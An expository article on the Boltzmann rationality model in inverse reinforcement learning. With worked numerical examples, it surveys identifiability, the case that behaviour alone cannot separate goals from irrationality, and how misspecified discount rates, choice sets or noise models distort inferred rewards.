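Some of the apparent noise in people's choices may come from memory. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) used a standard compression algorithm to measure regularity in the choices of 862 people, with higher scores meaning more regularity. People's choice sequences scored 1.73 on average, compared with 1.45 for a neural-network version of a standard reward-learning model and 1.74 for a version with more memory. Some of the behaviour that the standard model treated as random therefore depended on what had happened before.

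The dependence of choices on earlier choices affects estimates of β and of policy complexity. Suppose a person always alternates between two keys, whatever image appears. A softmax model fitted to the keys' values would give β = 0, and the estimated policy complexity would be close to zero because the image has no effect on the choice. But the person's next choice is completely predictable, and making it requires remembering the last one.

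## What the Boltzmann assumption gives reward inference, and what it costs when false

The experiments on people are evidence against a single β for all their choices, but researchers who infer rewards from behaviour often assume one anyway because it makes the calculation manageable. If an observer assumed instead that the agent always takes the best action, one slip would rule out the agent's true reward, and a few slips might leave only rewards under which all the actions are equally good. A Boltzmann policy gives every action a positive probability, so a slip makes the true reward less likely without ruling it out.

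The Boltzmann probabilities also change smoothly with the reward, so a computer can improve a guess at the reward in small steps. The observer looks for the reward with the highest average log-likelihood, L, which is the negative of the log loss from the forecasting game. At β = 1, L equals the demonstrator's expected total reward under the guess minus the soft value of the starting state. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) shows that this also holds when later rewards are discounted.

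If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is linear in the weights. The soft value is the maximum over policies of functions that are each linear in the weights plus a constant, so it is convex. L is therefore concave, and any local maximum of L is a global maximum.

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove that with such linear rewards, maximising L is the dual of the maximum-causal-entropy problem. The feature weights that maximise the likelihood are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature constraints, and the highest log-likelihood is minus the highest entropy, though their theorem omits the minus sign. In the running example, with actions worth 3, 2 and 0, the log-likelihood is −0.714 and the entropy is 0.714. An observer can therefore use the same program whether they regard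 the formula as a claim about the agent or only as a cautious forecast. If a neural network represents the reward, L may not be concave, and the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes bring no improvement.

### From choice frequencies to utilities

Suppose an agent takes three actions 70, 26 and 4 times in 100 choices, which is typical of the running example at β = 1. The log odds directly estimate the differences in utility as log(70/26) = 0.99 between the best and middle actions and log(26/4) = 1.87 between the middle and worst. The true differences are 1 and 2.

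These are only differences, so the observer has to fix the level by convention. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* fixes the sum of the rewards, σ, which for n actions gives

$$R(a)=\frac1\beta\Big(\log p(a)-\frac1n\sum_b\log p(b)\Big)+\frac{\sigma}{n}.$$

With σ = 5, the estimates are 2.95, 1.96 and 0.09.

The estimates are least reliable for rare actions. The standard error is 0.23 for the first difference and 0.54 for the second. The agent also has about a 3% chance of never taking the worst action in 100 choices, in which case the formula would put that action's utility at minus infinity.

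A more serious problem is that the observer learns about bad actions only from the agent's mistakes. If the agent took the worst action four times because its hand slipped, the observer would infer a reward only 1.87 below the middle action's, even if the worst action were disastrous.

### What stays hidden when the model is true

In sequential problems, even perfect knowledge of a Boltzmann policy does not determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any function v of the states, the reward

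$$r(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

produces the policy π and has v as its soft value. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. One number per state remains free.

For example, suppose a commuter with β = 1 hires a bicycle 73.1% of the time and otherwise walks, so hiring is worth 1 more than walking. The ride might be worth 1. Or hiring might have a reward of −9, because it includes a deposit of 10, and returning the bicycle a reward of 10. If every hire ends in a return and we ignore discounting, both reward functions lead to the same choices.

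The cases with and without a deposit lead to different choices if thieves start taking 10% of the bicycles after the ride but before the return. Without a deposit, hiring is still worth 1 more than walking, so the commuter hires 73.1% of the time. With a deposit, the advantage falls to zero and the commuter hires half the time.

The same change can reveal the hidden part of the reward. An observer who sees the log odds fall from 1 to 0 can infer that 10% of the deposit is worth 1, so the deposit is worth 10. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments, or two discount rates, are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if they differ sufficiently and β is known. A small difference is enough in theory but requires far more data. For the estimated effect of the deposit to be twice its standard error, an observer needs about 40 choices in each setting with thefts at 10%, and about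 400,000 with thefts at 0.1%.

An observer with data from only one environment can pick one reward from the set by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a least-squares representative and proves how accurately a finite sample can estimate it. More data improves that estimate but does not show that the representative is the true reward.

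Some questions do not depend on the choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the logarithm of the observed policy can replace the reward when comparing the values of policies in the same environment. Before the thefts, this logarithm correctly gives always hiring an advantage of 1 over always walking, with or without a deposit. After the thefts it still gives 1, which is wrong if there is a deposit.

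### Can behaviour separate goals from irrationality?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. For every possible reward, some planner produces the behaviour the observer sees. For example, a planner that ignores its reward could produce the observed policy whatever the reward is.

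Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce the policy with little extra code. A little more code then turns the policy into an absurd explanation, such as an agent that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. The absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any explanation can be.

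A sensible explanation would also have to describe the agent's biases, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that including these biases makes the explanation longer, but they do not prove it.

Their argument about reversed goals is stronger because it does not depend on how complex human biases are. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program. A Boltzmann agent with utilities of −3, −2 and 0 and β = −1 behaves exactly like one with utilities of 3, 2 and 0 and β = 1. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, since the reversed commuter would respond to bicycle thefts just as the original would.

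Less absurd explanations of the same observed choices can also have different implications for what would help the agent. Zeng, Hong and Garcia show that an agent makes Boltzmann choices if it always takes its best option but has private reasons that vary from one occasion to the next, provided these follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone offers to make the agent in the running example always take the action worth 3. This would raise its average utility from 2.635 to 3 if its other choices are mistakes, but lower it from 3.349 to 3 if it has private reasons for them.

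Armstrong and Mindermann consider several solutions. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help, because a planner that ignores its reward is fast. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the simplest absurd explanations, but other absurd explanations can divide the complexity evenly between the two. They propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People often agree about one another's goals, so they must already share some such assumptions. Assuming that β is positive is also a normative assumption, because it excludes the reversed explanation.

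An observer could also look inside the agent. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and bets against a confident opponent, Bob. She might want to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and bets when her chances are good, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confidence and bets when her chances are poor, she wants Bob to win. This approach is promising for a computer program whose variables an observer can read, but the observer still has to know what the variables stand for.

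The argument shows that an observer must assume something about the agent that behaviour alone cannot establish. Some assumptions may still be better than others, and an observer who accepts a few can test some of the rest.

### Which errors in the model are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when an observer who fits the wrong model still learns something correct. They assume unlimited data and a Boltzmann model that uses the value of each action when all later choices are optimal. The table shows what the observer is sure to recover for the original environment if the real agent gives every action a positive probability.

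| What the observer gets wrong | The best policies | The ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a constant β | Recovered | Recovered |
| β really varies between states | Recovered | No guarantee |
| The noise is not Boltzmann, but the agent takes the best actions most often | Recovered | No guarantee |
| The agent's discount rate | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The transition probabilities | No guarantee | No guarantee |

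If the goal is only to find the best policy, the Boltzmann assumption is much safer than its main rival, the assumption of perfect optimality, because the latter gives no protection against errors in the behavioural model.

A β that varies between states matters when the observer compares rewards across situations. Suppose a person has β = 2 at work and β = 0.5 at home, and in each place chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1. An observer who assumes β = 1 will infer that the difference is four times as large at work. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes replacing β with a function of the state. This can describe a person who is careful in some places and careless in others, but an observer cannot tell from the choices alone whether the stakes or the person's care changed.

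The observer's list of options can also be wrong. If a person keeps taking the middle action because they do not know about the best one, a Boltzmann observer will infer that the middle action is better. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, find that in the most extreme case the observer's belief moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. They also find that some errors about the options are much less harmful than others, so a designer may be able to favour the less harmful ones.

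### A short-sighted agent

Assuming the wrong discount rate can reverse the inferred preference even when the model fits the choices perfectly. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 in three steps. It follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 2 and a discount factor of 0.5, so the later reward has a present value of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. The agent takes the immediate reward 73.1% of the time.

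The observer knows β and the value of the immediate reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. To match the choices, the later reward x must satisfy 0.9³x = 0.5, so the observer concludes that x is 0.69. A helper who relied on this estimate and could deliver either reward immediately would give the agent the reward worth 1 instead of the one worth 4. More data from the same choice would make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate.

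A smaller error distorts the estimate less. If the agent's discount factor were 0.8, the observer would estimate the later reward at 2.81, which is too low but still more than 1. The ranking reverses only when the agent's discount factor is below about 0.57.

The observer can discover the error by changing the delay. If the reward of 4 comes after one step, the observer predicts that the agent will take the immediate reward 68% of the time, but the agent takes it only 12% of the time. The agent's choices at the two delays imply that γ³x = 0.5 and γx = 2, so γ = 0.5 and x = 4.

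An observer who knows an agent's bias can even learn more from its choices than from those of a perfectly rational agent. Without noise, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the later reward whether the delay is one step or three, which shows only that the reward is worth more than 1.37. The short-sighted agent takes it after one step but not after three, which shows that it is worth between 2 and 8.

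Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same contrast in simulations with random decision problems and a driving task. When they modeled the agent's irrationality correctly, its type made a fairly small difference to how well they could infer the reward. Treating every agent as Boltzmann with β = 10 harmed inference much more. This is a good reason to model known biases, although researchers who study people do not know the correct model in advance.

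### Do small errors in the model cause small errors in the reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a small error in the observer's model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any decision problem with continuous actions and any set of observations, there is a possible demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the observer's model in every state, but whose reward is far from the observer's estimate.

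The construction concentrates the difference between the real demonstrator and the Boltzmann model around the observed action. In the example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines which ones are good. Suppose the observer sees one action near 1, which is good when θ is high. The real demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model except when θ is almost zero, when it becomes a billion times more likely to act within a tiny interval around the observed action. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, this changes the policy by only about 0.01 nats of relative entropy. But the observed action is now strong evidence that θ is almost zero, while an observer who assumes the Boltzmann model would take it as evidence that θ is high.

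No ordinary person behaves like this, and Hong and colleagues also give a condition that rules it out. If the log-probability of every action is a concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least c, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac2c\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

where π* and θ* are the true policy and reward parameters, π̃ is the observer's model and θ̃ is the estimate. Halving the relative entropy then halves the bound on the squared error.

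The limit on the error depends heavily on c. For a Boltzmann choice between two options at β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better option. If the utilities never differ by more than 1, a relative entropy of 0.01 nats limits the typical error to about 0.32. If they can differ by 4.6, so that p reaches 99%, the limit rises to 1.4. The limit is therefore loosest when the agent's choices are nearly deterministic.

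Hong and colleagues also bound the relative entropy that a wrong discount factor can cause. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the bound is 720 nats, which is too large to be useful.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In three simulated mazes and a spacecraft-landing game, smaller errors in the model went with smaller errors in the reward. The result also held when they built the demonstrator from the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. But each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so the inference had little room to go wrong in unexpected ways.

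Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the error. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that doubling a reward changes this distance without changing which policies are better, and that two tiny rewards with opposite rankings can be close together. Their own measure ignores scale and is zero only when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

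When an agent's choices are nearly even, the seriousness of an inference error depends on how it is measured. Suppose an agent takes one of two options 50.5% of the time. A bias of one percentage point toward the other option reverses the inferred preference, which is the largest possible error in the ranking. The reversal is harmless if the agent is choosing carefully between almost equal options, but serious if it is choosing carelessly between very different ones. The observer cannot tell which case applies, because choices do not separate β from the scale of utility.

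### Mistakes that persist

A Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent of the last, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose an observer thinks roads A and B are equally likely to be the better one, by a reward of 1. At β = 1, each time a driver takes road B, the odds that B is better rise by a factor of 2.72. After ten trips on road B, they are about 22,000 to 1. If the driver formed one opinion at the start and never reconsidered it, the last nine trips add no evidence, and the odds should still be 2.72 to 1.

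*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) deals with this by treating the whole policy as random instead of each action. The observer starts with a probability distribution over the policies a person might follow and updates it while watching them. After seeing a few wrong turns, the observer predicts more wrong turns. The method matched models trained to imitate people, both in predicting human actions and in collaborating with humans, and needed far less data. This is good evidence that human errors persist, but the tests did not check whether the method recovers the right reward.

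Planning in large chunks can also cause persistent errors. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) simulated a taxi driver who knows the way to work and uses it as part of longer trips, even when it is not the shortest route. A standard Boltzmann model can account for the detour only by assigning a reward to driving on those streets. Cundy and Filan modeled the driver as making Boltzmann choices among whole routes as well as single moves, and their method stayed accurate where the standard one failed.

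It was also better at predicting which article people were trying to reach in Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia page to another. The drawback is the computation required, since the number of ways to divide a trip into routes can grow exponentially.

### Flexible rewards and agents that are still learning

Recent statistical methods relax other parts of the model. Van der Laan and colleagues let the reward and the transition probabilities take almost any form and still provide valid confidence intervals. But they still assume the softmax choice rule and a known discount factor, so the observer could not tell from their intervals that the agent is short-sighted.

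*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* relaxes the assumption that the agent already knows how much reward its actions bring, and considers two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. An observer can learn which action is best by watching it, but cannot in general learn how the other actions compare, because the learner may stop taking them. A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β keeps making mistakes even as its reward estimates improve, and these mistakes eventually reveal all the differences in utility.

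The method for the Boltzmann learner applies the earlier frequency formula to all the choices so far. Suppose the agent in the running example chooses at random 100 times before it learns what the actions are worth. The table shows the utility differences that its average frequencies imply at β = 1.

| Choices after learning | Best minus middle | Middle minus worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
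| 900 | 0.92 | 1.41 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | 1.92 |
| True value | 1 | 2 |

The early choices distort the estimate for the worst action most, because the agent rarely takes that action later. The paper's error bound also weakens as the probability of the rarest action falls. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann learner is still a poor model of bounded rationality, since a person would need exact estimates of every action's value to follow the rule perfectly.

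### When is a good prediction enough?

A false Boltzmann model can be good enough for predicting or imitating an agent in a familiar setting, because with suitable rewards it can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability. For example, a self-driving car can give way to pedestrians if it predicts where they will walk, even if the inferred reward doesn't describe what they want.

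The reward matters more when the setting changes, as it did for the commuter after the thefts, or when a system acts on a person's behalf. A system that optimises an inferred reward may also seek out situations the person rarely visited, where the data give the least evidence of what that person wants. Before relying on the reward, a researcher should test it on choices from a different setting, such as one with a new delay.

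Even a model that passes this test may not be enough to determine how to help. The short-sighted agent has a discount factor of 0.5 whether it truly cares less about later rewards or is impatient and will regret its choices. If the agent can have either a reward of 1 now or a reward of 4 in three steps, a helper should choose the immediate reward in the first case and the later one in the second. Asking the person may help, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.
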